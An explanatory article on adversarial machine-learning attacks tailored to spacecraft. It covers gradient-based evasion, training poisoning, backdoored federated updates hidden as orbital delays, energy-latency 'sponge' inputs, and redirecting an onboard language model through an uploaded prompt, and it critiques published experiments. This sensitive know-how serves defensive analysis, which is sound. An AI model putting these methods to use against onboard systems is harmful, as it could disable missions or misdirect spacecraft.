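# Adversarial machine learning attacks tailored to spacecraft

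## Machine learning on board spacecraft and how it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. For instance, engineers might collect several thousand satellite images with the clouds marked. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model marks clouds correctly in new images. The trained model usually works well on ordinary inputs but can fail badly on inputs that an attacker has carefully chosen.

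Most research on adversarial attacks against machine learning concerns computers on the ground. Space agencies and companies have begun to fly onboard models, which run on the spacecraft rather than in a data centre that receives its data. Shigol, Peled and colleagues argue in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* that existing frameworks for assessing attacks do not cover this case, because limited power, radiation and brief communication windows change both which attacks are feasible and how much harm they do. A tailored attack, also called "bespoke" in the literature, is one whose feasibility or effect depends on a property of spacecraft. A general-purpose attack is one developed without regard to where the model runs. Whether the difference matters in practice depends on how both spacecraft and attacks work.

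### A spacecraft as a computer system

Engineers divide a spacecraft into a bus and a payload. The bus keeps the spacecraft working. It includes the solar panels and batteries; the attitude control system, which measures and changes the direction the spacecraft points; the radio for commands and telemetry; and the command and data handling system, which consists of processors, memory and the connections between them. Telemetry is the stream of measurements, such as temperatures and voltages, that people on the ground use to judge the spacecraft's health. The payload is the equipment the mission exists to carry, such as a camera or a communications package.

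The main onboard computer belongs to the bus. Its flight software checks incoming commands, carries out stored schedules, collects telemetry and moves data between subsystems. Designers choose this computer for reliability, and it is slower than a phone's. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main processor on NASA's Perseverance rover, launched to Mars in 2020, runs at 200 MHz with 256 MB of memory. Recent missions therefore tend to run image-processing networks on a second computer in the payload, often with a commercial chip. An attacker who corrupts a model on the payload computer does not automatically control the bus, and the damage depends on what passes between the two computers.

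The ground segment consists of the antennas, the mission control centre and the centres that process the data. A satellite in low Earth orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres per second, and the Earth blocks its view of any given antenna for most of the day. The periods when the satellite and antenna can exchange data are called contact windows. *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one ground station gets a few windows per day, each lasting up to about ten minutes, and that a small satellite's radio link usually runs at 30 to 100 megabits per second. At those rates, a ten-minute window carries about 2 to 7.5 gigabytes. Because orbits are predictable, operators can work from a contact plan, which *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) describes as a schedule of coming windows with their capacities and delays. More ground stations provide more contact time, but small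 operators often cannot afford them.

Outside contact windows, the spacecraft runs unattended. When the flight software detects a fault that it cannot resolve, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode. It switches off whatever is not essential, keeps the batteries charged and the radio receiver on, and leaves the diagnosis to engineers on the ground. The payload normally stops working, and so does any model running on it. Safe mode protects the spacecraft, but triggering it might be enough for an attacker who only wants to interrupt a mission for a day.

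### One image, from sensor to ground

Φ-Sat-2, a nine-kilogram satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched on 16 August 2024 to test onboard AI, is a well-documented example of how a spacecraft processes images. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) describes the process. The satellite makes about twelve acquisitions a day, and its camera records each scene in seven colour bands and one black-and-white band. A dedicated payload computer corrects the brightness, removes noise, aligns the bands, works out where on Earth the pixels lie and converts their values to reflectance. Then the AI applications run. A cloud detector ranks images for transmission and supplies its cloud map to the other applications, so they don't have to detect clouds themselves. Those applications draw street maps, find and classify ships, compress images, and look for wildfires and for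 marine anomalies such as oil spills. The satellite then sends the stored data to the ground over one radio link. Commands and telemetry travel over another, which ESA's *Facts and figures* identifies as a two-way S-band link.

Someone could interfere at nearly every step of this path, though the steps demand very different things of an attacker.

Attacking through the scene being imaged requires the least access. A person who paints a roof, spreads camouflage or points a laser at the camera changes the model's input without touching any of the operator's computers. This is a physical attack, which alters what the sensor records. A digital attack alters data inside the system, such as pixel values in the payload computer's memory, so the attacker needs access to that system. One possible route is the upload path. ESA's *New satellite demonstrates the power of AI for Earth observation* explains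 that Φ-Sat-2 runs applications that operators can install and control remotely, and Albani and colleagues list uploading, updating and chaining applications among the platform's features. If several chained applications rely on one cloud map, an attacker who corrupts the cloud detector also corrupts their inputs.

Attacks can also start on the ground. During the mission, staff compare each application's performance with its requirements, then retune and re-upload those that fall short, so corrupted training data on the ground could affect the satellite through a routine update. The model's weights are also stored in the satellite's memory, where radiation or a deliberate fault can change them. The radio links are vulnerable to jamming (overwhelming a signal with noise) and spoofing (imitating a legitimate signal).

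A wrong output does more harm when nobody can check it. If a filter wrongly deletes an image as cloudy, it also deletes the evidence of the mistake. ESA originally meant Φ-Sat-2 to send down only the applications' results, but during commissioning the team decided to provide the fuller images as well, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). That lets people on the ground compare input with output, but it also gives outsiders images from the sensor that feeds the models. About 3,000 were available by March 2026, free to anyone who registers, and an attacker could use them to train a substitute model. Releasing the images is probably worth the risk for a research mission, but an operator of a surveillance satellite might decide otherwise.

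The models on Φ-Sat-2 produce information for people. Lupu and colleagues used a model's output to move the satellite bus itself, with Edge Node Lite, a payload on a small satellite in low Earth orbit. They trained a network in orbit to find the Moon in thermal images, using 40 images whose labels they had prepared on the ground and uploaded. A filter smoothed the Moon's estimated position, the payload computer turned it into a pointing command, and a microcontroller passed that command to the attitude control system.

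In the early tracking runs, the team had mistakenly set a control factor to 2, so when the Moon was 10 pixels off centre, the software commanded a turn of 20 pixels. Combined with delays in the control loop, this made the satellite swing past its target. In the worst run, the pointing error averaged 580 pixels over the first three minutes. After corrections, the last two runs averaged 7.4 and 13.5 pixels. The experiment involved no attacker and did not measure how well an attack would work, but it shows that an error in an image-processing chain can move the whole spacecraft through a control path that its designers intended. In some of the earlier runs, the software also let the estimated position fall outside the image. Limiting such outputs is a simple defence against both mistakes and attacks.

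### What onboard models do, and how mature they are

Lupu and colleagues trace machine learning in space back to NASA's Earth Observing-1, launched in 2000, and count the French satellite DEMETER of 2004 as the first to carry a neural network for scientific signal processing. Histories of onboard deep learning usually start with Φ-Sat-1, which ESA launched in September 2020. Its cloud filter examined images in orbit so that the satellite could avoid transmitting pictures of cloud. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) reports that the filter's network, CloudScout, classified 92% of test images correctly, took 325 milliseconds per run, drew 1.8 watts and occupied 2.1 megabytes. Cloud filtering was an early use of onboard deep learning because the task is small and a mistake can lose an image but does not endanger the satellite.

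Some onboard applications of machine learning are in regular use, some have been demonstrated in orbit, and others exist only in simulation. Papers often list them side by side as if all were flying, so it helps to check the status of each.

Regular use of machine learning on spacecraft is the least documented. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence Capabilities by Hybridizing a Neural Network on a Satellite* (Chavier, Bonham-Carter and colleagues, 2023) cites three systems that the Perseverance rover uses on Mars to plan drives, schedule activities and select rocks for study. These rely largely on conventional algorithms, so we can learn little from them about attacks on trained models. SmartCam, a neural network on ESA's OPS-SAT, is a closer example, although OPS-SAT was an experimental satellite. SmartCam sorted pictures into "Earth", "Edge of Space" and "Bad" to help decide which to send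 down first, and the paper calls it ESA's first use of AI for onboard scheduling on a mission in flight.

Demonstrations in orbit, by contrast, have multiplied. Lupu and colleagues list CogniSAT-6, which the company Ubotica launched in March 2024, as having onboard ship detection and dynamic targeting, in which software on the satellite uses a model's latest findings to choose where to point next. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports that an AI pilot has also run on a satellite in low Earth orbit.

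*SpaceMoE* (2026) dates the first reported run of a language model in orbit to September 2024, by the Chinese company Guoxing Aerospace. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a processor from ground data centres, and later used it to train a small language model. The company Loft Orbital's satellite YAM-9 reached orbit on 28 November 2025 (*YAM-9*, Loft Orbital, 2025). *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Loft Orbital ran a model that takes both images and text on YAM-9 on 16 April 2026, and describes the run as the first of its kind. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin data-centre platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026).

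Systems described as "demonstrated" vary widely in how much they have done in orbit. In ground tests, the software on YAM-9 recognised what was in 88.2% of about 7,960 images. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports that it had made only two live captures in orbit by July 2026. Φ-Sat-2 needed nine months of commissioning, and ESA still called it a demonstrator afterwards. In March 2026, the agency was planning to extend the mission by a year.

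Most research on the remaining uses still relies on simulation. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 papers on onboard models for Earth-orbiting satellites and found that only seven involved any testing in orbit. The review ended in early 2024, so the share has probably risen since.

| Use of the model | Furthest stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering clouds, ranking images for downlink | Repeated flights, near-routine on some missions | Φ-Sat-1, OPS-SAT, Φ-Sat-2 |
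| Finding ships, fires and floods | Demonstrated in orbit | CogniSAT-6, Φ-Sat-2 |
| Choosing targets and pointing the spacecraft | Demonstrated in orbit | CogniSAT-6, Edge Node Lite |
| Describing images on request in plain language | Demonstrated in orbit, few captures | YAM-9 |
| Detecting faults from telemetry | Experiments in orbit; otherwise advice to operators | OPS-SAT; Shigol and colleagues |
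| Evading jammers | Simulated on board | Shigol and colleagues |
| Steering communication beams between regions | Simulated | Shigol and colleagues |
| Routing traffic between satellites | Mostly simulated | Shigol and colleagues |

Risk rankings should be read with these stages in mind. Shigol and colleagues conclude that anti-jamming control and fault detection from telemetry are especially vulnerable. They also report that the first is still experimental and the second mostly advises human operators. Their ranking may well be right about what would happen if operators came to depend on such models, but it does not describe a present danger to satellites in service.

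### How attackers can make a model fail

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. As Shigol and colleagues summarise it, the taxonomy separates predictive models, which classify or estimate, from generative models, which produce text or images. It then classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker's capabilities are what they can read, change or send.

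The goal may be to break integrity, so that the model gives wrong outputs; availability, so that it gives none in time; or privacy, so that it reveals its training data or its own workings. The main kinds of attack then look like this:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Usual goal | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input to a finished model so that the output is wrong | Integrity | Influence over the scene or the recorded data |
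| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the training process | Integrity or availability | A way to alter data, labels or training software |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on | Integrity | A way into training or the model file, then a way to present the trigger |
| Model extraction | Copies the model or reconstructs a close imitation | Privacy | Many of its outputs, or physical signals such as power use |
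| Energy-latency attack | Makes the model use more time or power than planned | Availability | Influence over inputs, or over the model itself |

Evasion is the easiest to state exactly. Let *x* be an image, as a list of pixel values, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from *y*. A standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method, computes the altered image *x′* in one step:

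x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ *L* shows whether making each pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient and shifts each pixel by a small amount *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. Training uses the same mathematics to lower the loss by changing the model's weights instead of the image.

The change to each pixel can be small because the effects add up across the image. Suppose a toy model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports "cloud" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each shift lowers the total by 0.0002 on average, but together they lower it by 2. An image that scored 1.5 now scores -0.5 and is labelled "clear".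 Real networks behave enough like simple sums for the same method to work when the changes are small. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate such altered images and train the model to label them correctly.

To use the formula, an attacker must be able to compute the gradient, which depends on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs and estimates useful changes by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the changes on a substitute model, and these often fool the real one too. The formula also requires control over individual pixels, which someone on the ground below a satellite does not have, however much they know about the model.

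An attacker's knowledge of a model is therefore separate from their access to the system that trains or runs it. YAM-9 carries Gemma 3, whose weights Google publishes, so anyone can study the model in white-box detail (unless the operators have modified it) and still have no way to send the satellite anything. On Edge Node Lite, a person who altered the 40 label files before upload would have poisoned the training without knowing what kind of network it was. Poisoning should therefore not be classified as a white-box attack, because "poisoning" describes what the attacker can change and "white-box" describes what the attacker knows. A defender who confuses the two may keep a model secret while leaving its training data open to tampering. Defenders can address this by checking where data and labels came from, but not by keeping the weights secret.

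Unlike predictive models, generative models also take instructions as input. The developers of the software on YAM-9 write that "re-targeting amounts to editing and uploading a new prompt", where operators previously had to write command sequences, revalidate software and uplink new programs. This is convenient for scientists, but it also means that a person with permission to send text could redirect the model without changing any software, and a check designed to catch altered programs would not detect this.

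## What makes an attack specific to spacecraft

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) predicted that once spacecraft began to train models on board, they would face "bespoke AML [adversarial machine learning] attacks that exploit characteristics inherent in spacecraft".

In one of their two examples, malware raises the number of epochs (complete passes through the training data) until training exhausts the spacecraft's computing power. The other concerns federated learning, in which each satellite in a group trains its own copy of a model and shares the resulting changes with the rest. A corrupted satellite could then send its neighbours a poisoned or backdoored update over the links between them.

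Onboard training was rare when the paper appeared, but several satellites have now done it. Lupu and colleagues ran three training experiments on Edge Node Lite in August and December 2025. Sixty epochs took about 13 minutes, and at that rate 10,000 epochs would take about 36 hours. The payload's storage drive recorded only about 45 hours of operation in a year. An attacker who changed only the number of epochs could therefore use up most of a year's normal running time, unless something interrupted the training, such as a time limit enforced by a separate program or chip.

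### The six parameters

Thummala and colleagues sort the threats to a spacecraft by whether its model is predictive or generative, and then by six parameters.

| Parameter | How it changes the threat |
|---|---|
| Mission and operating context | For a landing rocket, a wrong position matters far more than leaked training data |
| Resource limits | Small models may fail against attacks that larger ones resist, and extra computation drains power |
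| Learning architecture, method and stage | Training before launch exposes the process to intruders on the ground; federated learning exposes it to other satellites |
| Storage | An attacker could fill a solid-state drive by adding useless layers to a model, or alter decision thresholds in a small memory chip |
| Command access | Someone who can upload software can replace or delete the model |
| Model exposure | Insiders may leak a model's details; similar training data and shared software help transfer attacks |

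Some of these parameters are not particular to spacecraft. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that the learning method and stage predict the likely attack on any kind of target. In discussing model exposure, they argue that spacecraft used to be protected by accident, because each ran its own custom software and an attack on one was unlikely to work on another. Now that missions share open-source flight software, the same attack may work on many of them. If that is right, standardisation could make general-purpose attacks more useful against spacecraft and give attackers less reason to develop tailored ones.

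The six parameters are most useful as a checklist for engineers assessing a mission. They are not enough to show whether a given attack is tailored to spacecraft, because that requires a comparison with the same model in another setting.

### A test for tailoring

An attack is tailored to spacecraft if it would stop working or matter less once the onboard model was moved to a data centre, where it would have mains power, a permanent network connection, inputs supplied by its owner and staff who could restart it. Otherwise, it is a general-purpose attack that happens to have a spacecraft as its target.

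An attacker can tailor the input, delivery or consequence of an attack to spacecraft, and may tailor only one of them. Tailoring the input means designing the altered data around what a spacecraft's sensors record. For example, a pattern on a roof must still work when a camera photographs it from hundreds of kilometres away. Tailoring the delivery means using a route that exists because the target is a spacecraft, such as an upload during a contact window. Tailoring the consequence means causing an ordinary error that does unusual harm, such as a false alarm from a fault detector that puts a satellite into safe mode.

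Only the consequences of the epoch attack are specific to spacecraft. The same malware would work in a data centre, but there it would waste electricity until somebody stopped the job. On a satellite, it could drain the battery or take time from the mission while nobody was in contact.

An attacker can tailor the federated-learning attack to spacecraft by exploiting communication delays. Satellites that miss a contact send their updates late and base them on an outdated version of the shared model. The other satellites have to accept these updates or lose much of the group's work. Lin and colleagues warn that malicious updates can pass for legitimate ones held up by orbital delays. In a data centre, where machines can exchange updates within seconds, a late and unusual update would stand out. Lin and colleagues call for checks that account for the network's changing layout and are light enough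 to run on board. Such a check might compare an update's delay with the contact plan. Even then, a damaged update would not prove an attack, because radiation can corrupt updates too, as Wang notes.

Comparing spacecraft with a data centre is a weak test, though, because cars and drones also have small computers, exposed cameras and unreliable links. An attack that exploits these features can pass the test without being specific to spacecraft. Thummala and colleagues advise spacecraft engineers to consult car companies because the two kinds of embedded system share vulnerabilities. A stricter test would use a drone as the comparison, which would rule out exposed cameras but still count delays set by orbits as spacecraft-specific.

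### The learning-rate experiment

Thummala and colleagues also carried out two attacks in simulation, using NASA's core Flight System (cFS), an open-source collection of flight-software modules that has flown on missions such as the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. They connected their models to cFS through OnAIR, a Python framework. According to NASA's *The On-board Artificial Intelligence Research (OnAIR) Platform*, its purpose is to explore research concepts in a simulated environment. Gizzi, Chase and colleagues (2025), in *OnAIR*, also describe a 2024 flight test of the framework on a payload at the International Space Station, using a 100 MHz processor. That test applied a Kalman filter, a conventional method for estimating changing quantities, to forty telemetry values. The simulation therefore used software that has flown in space, but the OnAIR flight test did not involve models like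 the ones attacked.

For the first attack, the data came from one suborbital flight of New Shepard, a reusable rocket built by the company Blue Origin. Thummala and colleagues trained a regression model, which predicts a number, to estimate one component of the vehicle's change in velocity from other velocities and angles. They imagined an intruder who had broken into ground systems and could rewrite the spacecraft's storage drive. Their malware left the data alone and changed the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model. The training rule is:

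θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇J(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J for the loss and η for the learning rate. The malware set η between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model.

A model with a single parameter θ shows why this is destructive. Suppose it predicts θx and trains repeatedly on one example, with half the squared error as its loss. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηx², where η is the learning rate. If x² is 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the error at every step. A rate of 0.62 multiplies it by −5.2, so the prediction overshoots the target and lands about five times as far away on the other side. After 18 steps, an error of 1 has grown to about 8 × 10¹², and its square to about 6 × 10²⁵.

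The measured errors reached the same enormous scale:

| Learning rate | Who set it | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Experimenters | about 0 |
| 0.05 | Experimenters | 3 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | Experimenters | 1.28 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.5 | Experimenters | 3.46 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.62 | Malware | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.80 | Malware | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.85 | Malware | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.90 | Malware | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

The learning rate is the only difference between the first four rows, which Thummala and colleagues present as the normal model, and the last four, which they present as the poisoned one. The "normal" model was already useless at 0.05, a tenth of the lowest rate the malware would choose. The informative comparison is therefore between 0.001, where training works, and all the other rates. It confirms that too high a learning rate ruins training, which isn't specific to spacecraft and could be shown on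 a laptop with house-price data.

The measurements don't depend on the model being on a spacecraft, but the consequences of prediction errors might, since a vehicle that navigates badly during descent can't stop and wait for help. Thummala and colleagues infer from prediction error alone that navigation would be totally compromised. They did not simulate a vehicle's descent to the ground.

That inference holds only if nothing checks the model's output. A mean squared error of 10²⁵ corresponds to a typical error of about three trillion units. In metres per second, that would be some ten thousand times the speed of light. A simple limit on physically possible values would reject such predictions, and a test on held-out data would reject the model before deployment. Wang recommends checks of this kind before updates, along with staged rollout and the ability to restore the previous version.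 Edge Node Lite has a crude form of rollback. Its file system keeps a snapshot from launch, and a separate microcontroller can trigger a return to it. An attacker who wanted to crash a vehicle would probably do better with small, plausible errors, which this experiment did not include.

### The noise experiment

The second attack used NASA's footage of the Perseverance rover landing on Mars in February 2021. Thummala and colleagues split the video into frames and gave them to a classifier trained to recognise craters, as a stand-in for the rover's search for safe ground. Malware added random noise to each frame before it reached the classifier. The classifier had marked craters with more than 50% confidence in the original frames, but could no longer identify them in the noisy ones.

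The malware replaced each pixel of brightness *x* with a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean *x*. The typical change is the square root of *x*, so a pixel of brightness 100 changes by about 10. Cameras naturally produce the same kind of noise because light arrives as separate particles, so a landing system has to tolerate some of it even without an attack.

Random noise is also much weaker than the gradient method. If the pixel shifts in the earlier toy cloud detector went in random directions, most of them would cancel out, and the total would typically change by about a hundredth as much. Thummala and colleagues say that they chose Poisson noise for simplicity and that an attacker could use the fast gradient sign method for a less visible attack, but they did not compare the two. Their result shows that this classifier handles noisy images badly, but it is little evidence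 of how the classifier would respond to an optimised attack.

The rover did not use a crater classifier to navigate either. *Terrain Relative Navigation*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the system, says that it used "traditional template matching". The software compared patches of the descent images with a stored map, first matching 15 landmarks across three images and then up to 150 landmarks in each image. It combined the matches with readings from motion sensors. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) adds that engineers had mapped the hazards from orbital images before launch. The lander worked out where it was and looked up safe ground nearby, so it did not have to recognise craters as dangerous during the descent. It touched down 5 metres from its chosen point.

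Heavy noise might still have disrupted the matching, although each patch in the first stage contained 128 by 128 pixels, and random errors tend to cancel over that many. The vehicle could also land without the system (Johnson, 2021, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*). In JPL's *Landing NASA's Mars 2020 Rover with Terrain Relative Navigation*, the engineer Swati Mohan puts the chance of a safe landing at 80 to 85% without it and 99% with it. Disabling the system would therefore have made failure about fifteen to twenty times as likely. Those figures don't cover a system that reports a false position with high confidence, which could be worse than having none.

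To deliver the attack, the scenario requires a rootkit (malware that hides itself while keeping deep access) on the cFS software bus, which carries messages between flight-software modules. The rootkit could then change frames between the camera and the model. This is the part of the experiment most specific to spacecraft. Thummala and colleagues criticise earlier research on image attacks for not explaining how the altered data would enter the onboard computer. Their own experiment begins with the malware already in place, so it leaves the same gap, which physical attacks don't have.

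Both experiments assume access that would let an intruder do damage in simpler ways, and Thummala and colleagues expect such intruders to prefer blunt methods like deleting the model. They fault SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on space systems, for listing generic countermeasures, yet most of the defences they recommend (input filtering, secrecy about models, monitoring for odd behaviour) would suit almost any machine-learning system. General advice can still be useful, and authenticating the messages between camera and model would be a sensible precaution on a spacecraft too.

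### Markings on a landing ship

Thummala and colleagues describe the most clearly tailored attack in the same paper but did not test it. The first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket can land on an uncrewed ship at sea. They suggest that someone could alter the ship's visual markings so that the rocket's computer vision misjudges the landing. The attacker would need to reach the ship's deck but would not need access to the rocket's software.

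The data-centre test gives a different result here because the delivery depends on a camera descending towards an object that other people can reach, and the consequence depends on the physics of landing. In a data centre, the same mistake about the image would mislabel a file. Blackmore, drawing on SpaceX's experience, explains in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* that a rocket has to reach zero velocity at exactly zero altitude. It crashes if it stops too low, and if it stops too high, it starts to rise again and the only option is to cut the engines and fall. There is rarely enough propellant for another attempt.

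It is doubtful, though, whether the attack would work on Falcon 9. Blackmore calls GPS a great asset for landing on Earth and discusses matching camera images to maps only for other worlds, where GPS is unavailable. Thummala and colleagues offer no evidence that the rocket reads the ship's markings, and repainting the deck would achieve nothing if it doesn't. The example is therefore more useful for showing how an attack can be tailored to a spacecraft than for warning about Falcon 9.

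The nearest experiment is in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023), which simulated a quadcopter drone landing on a moving ground vehicle. The attack changed the images of the vehicle's landing markers and falsified the drone's sensor readings, keeping the two consistent over time. This degraded the drone's control enough to make a mission fail, without alerting its anomaly detector. Because the attack altered both the images and the sensor readings, the result doesn't show that paint alone would be enough. It suggests that comparing the camera with other sensors is a useful defence if the attacker can't falsify those too.

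Under the stricter test, the landing-ship attack would be specific to spacecraft mainly in what happens after the camera is misled. Altered markings are a general problem for vehicles that land by sight, including drones, but a quadcopter can hover or climb away for another attempt, which the rocket cannot do.

### Work since 2024

Later research has developed these predictions more than it has tested them. Shigol and colleagues took a general method for scoring attacks on machine learning and added weights for the model's location, the satellite's orbit and the type of operator. For location, they gave user equipment a weight of 1.0, ground systems 0.7, the payload 0.4 and the bus 0.1, with higher numbers meaning an easier attack. They describe the weights as heuristic and ran no new attacks.

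The weights mostly concern what this report calls delivery, or how easily an attacker can reach the model. None directly represents electrical power, radiation or contact time, the constraints that prompted the study. Poisoning and evasion were among the top-ranked attacks for all five applications scored, including one at a network operations centre on the ground. Attacks on computing time also ranked among the top attacks for that ground system, although they might seem especially suited to spacecraft. The rankings therefore don't separate tailored attacks from general-purpose ones.

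Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed satellite incident caused by adversarial machine learning, which they classify as a prospective threat. Their study, *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023), has since been extended to cover more than 200 reported incidents from 1962 to 2026. The lack of confirmed incidents may partly reflect how few satellites have depended on onboard models, so it is weak evidence about what attackers could do as that number grows.

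An onboard model has turned at least one satellite besides Edge Node Lite. AFRL (2026), the US Air Force's research laboratory, reported in July that a neural network uploaded after launch had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard-sized units, without human intervention. Shigol and colleagues rated the bus as the hardest place to attack because its parts are tightly integrated, but uploading a model by radio weakens that protection. Someone who corrupted the file before upload could affect where the satellite points without breaking into the bus.

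## Limited computing power and energy

A satellite has only the computer, solar panels and battery it carried at launch, so it can't add processors when its models grow, as a data centre can. Engineers call these restrictions size, weight and power limits. According to Lin and colleagues, a satellite weighing tens of kilograms rarely has more than 200 watts in total and gives 10 to 50 of them to its computing payload. For about 30 minutes of each 90-minute orbit, the satellite is in the Earth's shadow and its panels produce no power, so running a model during that time drains the battery.

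Almost all the power a processor uses turns into heat, which is harder to get rid of in space because there is no air to carry it away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 27 °C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so losing 10 watts takes at least 220 square centimetres, more than two faces of a ten-centimetre CubeSat.

Radiation-hardened chips also need slower clocks and larger circuits, as Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*. Their example is an onboard computer from EnduroSat that runs at 180 or 216 MHz and supports 2 megabytes of memory. Even the 2.1-megabyte cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1 would not fit. According to Lin and colleagues, hardened processors perform fewer than one billion floating-point calculations per second, while commercial graphics processors perform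 up to a few trillion.

Many payload computers use commercial chips because of that gap in speed. The radar satellite Chaohu-1, launched in 2022, carries a Jetson Xavier NX, a compact Nvidia computer with a graphics processor. *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* reports that a more powerful board from the same family, the Jetson AGX Orin, performs up to 275 trillion low-precision operations per second and has power settings of 15, 30 and 50 watts. The top setting would use all the power a small satellite has for computing. Larger satellites can support more powerful hardware, such as Starcloud's data-centre processor in orbit.

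Engineers fit a model within these limits by choosing a smaller network, pruning it (removing weights that contribute little) or quantising it (storing its numbers with fewer bits). In discussing resource limits, Thummala and colleagues claim that small models are easier to fool and that attackers can drain scarce energy, but they don't separate the two claims or test either. The claims need different evidence, and a change that makes a model easier to fool could make it harder for attackers to drain energy through it.

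### Whether small models are easier to fool

A small network has less capacity to learn both its task and resistance to altered inputs, so there is reason to worry that it is easier to fool. Quantisation might seem to help the defender by rounding away small changes.

The toy cloud detector from earlier shows why rounding may not help. Suppose it first rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, which lie about 0.067 apart. The attacker's shift of 0.02 is about 30% of that gap. If brightness values are spread evenly, about 30% of the pixels move one level and the rest stay at the same level. The average shift is still 0.02, so the total still falls by about 2 and the detector's answer changes from "cloud" to "clear".

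*Latency NMS Attacks* offers some evidence from real networks on which weaknesses carry over between models. It re-tested four published attacks on object detectors, networks that find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. The attacks aimed to slow the detectors down, not to cause wrong answers. According to a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, an attack built for one version or size of the YOLO detector did not work on another, but one of the four still worked after the target was quantised to 8 bits. A compressed copy can therefore keep the weaknesses of its original, while a smaller model from the same family may not share them. An operator who flies a compressed version of a public model should assume that attackers can practise on the original.

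Pruning can help against attacks that increase a model's energy use. Gu and colleagues report that it cut the extra energy used by a tampered sensing model from about four times the normal amount to 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy. Adding spectral bands, but not parameters, made a cloud detector more robust to attacks that cause wrong answers.

None of these results compares the error rates of a model and its compressed copy under the same attack, so they don't settle Thummala and colleagues' claim. They do suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to robustness. The safest course is to test the exact compressed model that will fly. Bouhlal and Brust found that converting their ship-detection model to 16-bit numbers hurt its performance even without an attack, and they went back to the original.

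### Inputs that waste time and energy

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can raise a model's energy use through its inputs alone. Two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation, for two reasons. First, language models split text into pieces called tokens, and the computation they need grows with the number of tokens they read and write. "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, the same word with one wrong letter makes seven, and a string of sixteen letters and slashes makes sixteen. Second, many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some chips save energy by skipping the zeros, so an input that produces fewer zeros reduces the saving.

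Such inputs often increased the energy use and delay of language models about thirtyfold. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's online translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Image models, the kind most satellites carry, proved much less vulnerable. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that found at most about 3% more energy use in image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that much simpler images, with uniform surfaces, had a similar effect to the optimised ones. Satellites photograph many nearly uniform scenes, such as open ocean, so operators may have to allow for the extra energy use even without an attack.

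A network that runs a fixed sequence of operations takes about the same time on every image. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, point out, an attacker who wants to slow a system down needs a step whose processing time depends on the input. They found one in object detectors. These networks often propose several boxes for the same object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression compares the boxes and deletes duplicates. With *n* boxes there are about *n*²/2 pairs to compare, so for large *n* the time is roughly

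T ≈ α · n²

where α depends on the hardware and the arrangement of the boxes. Twice as many boxes take four times as long.

In a white-box digital attack, Chen and colleagues altered images so that the detector YOLOv5s proposed over 20,000 false objects in more than 90% of them. On a Jetson NX, the processing time for an image rose about 13-fold, from 16.4 to 210 milliseconds.

A thirteenfold slowdown adding a fifth of a second would hardly matter to Φ-Sat-2, which makes about twelve acquisitions a day. If the satellite cut each acquisition into 1,000 tiles and an attacker controlled them all, a 10-watt accelerator would use about half a watt-hour more per acquisition, or 6.6 watt-hours more per day.

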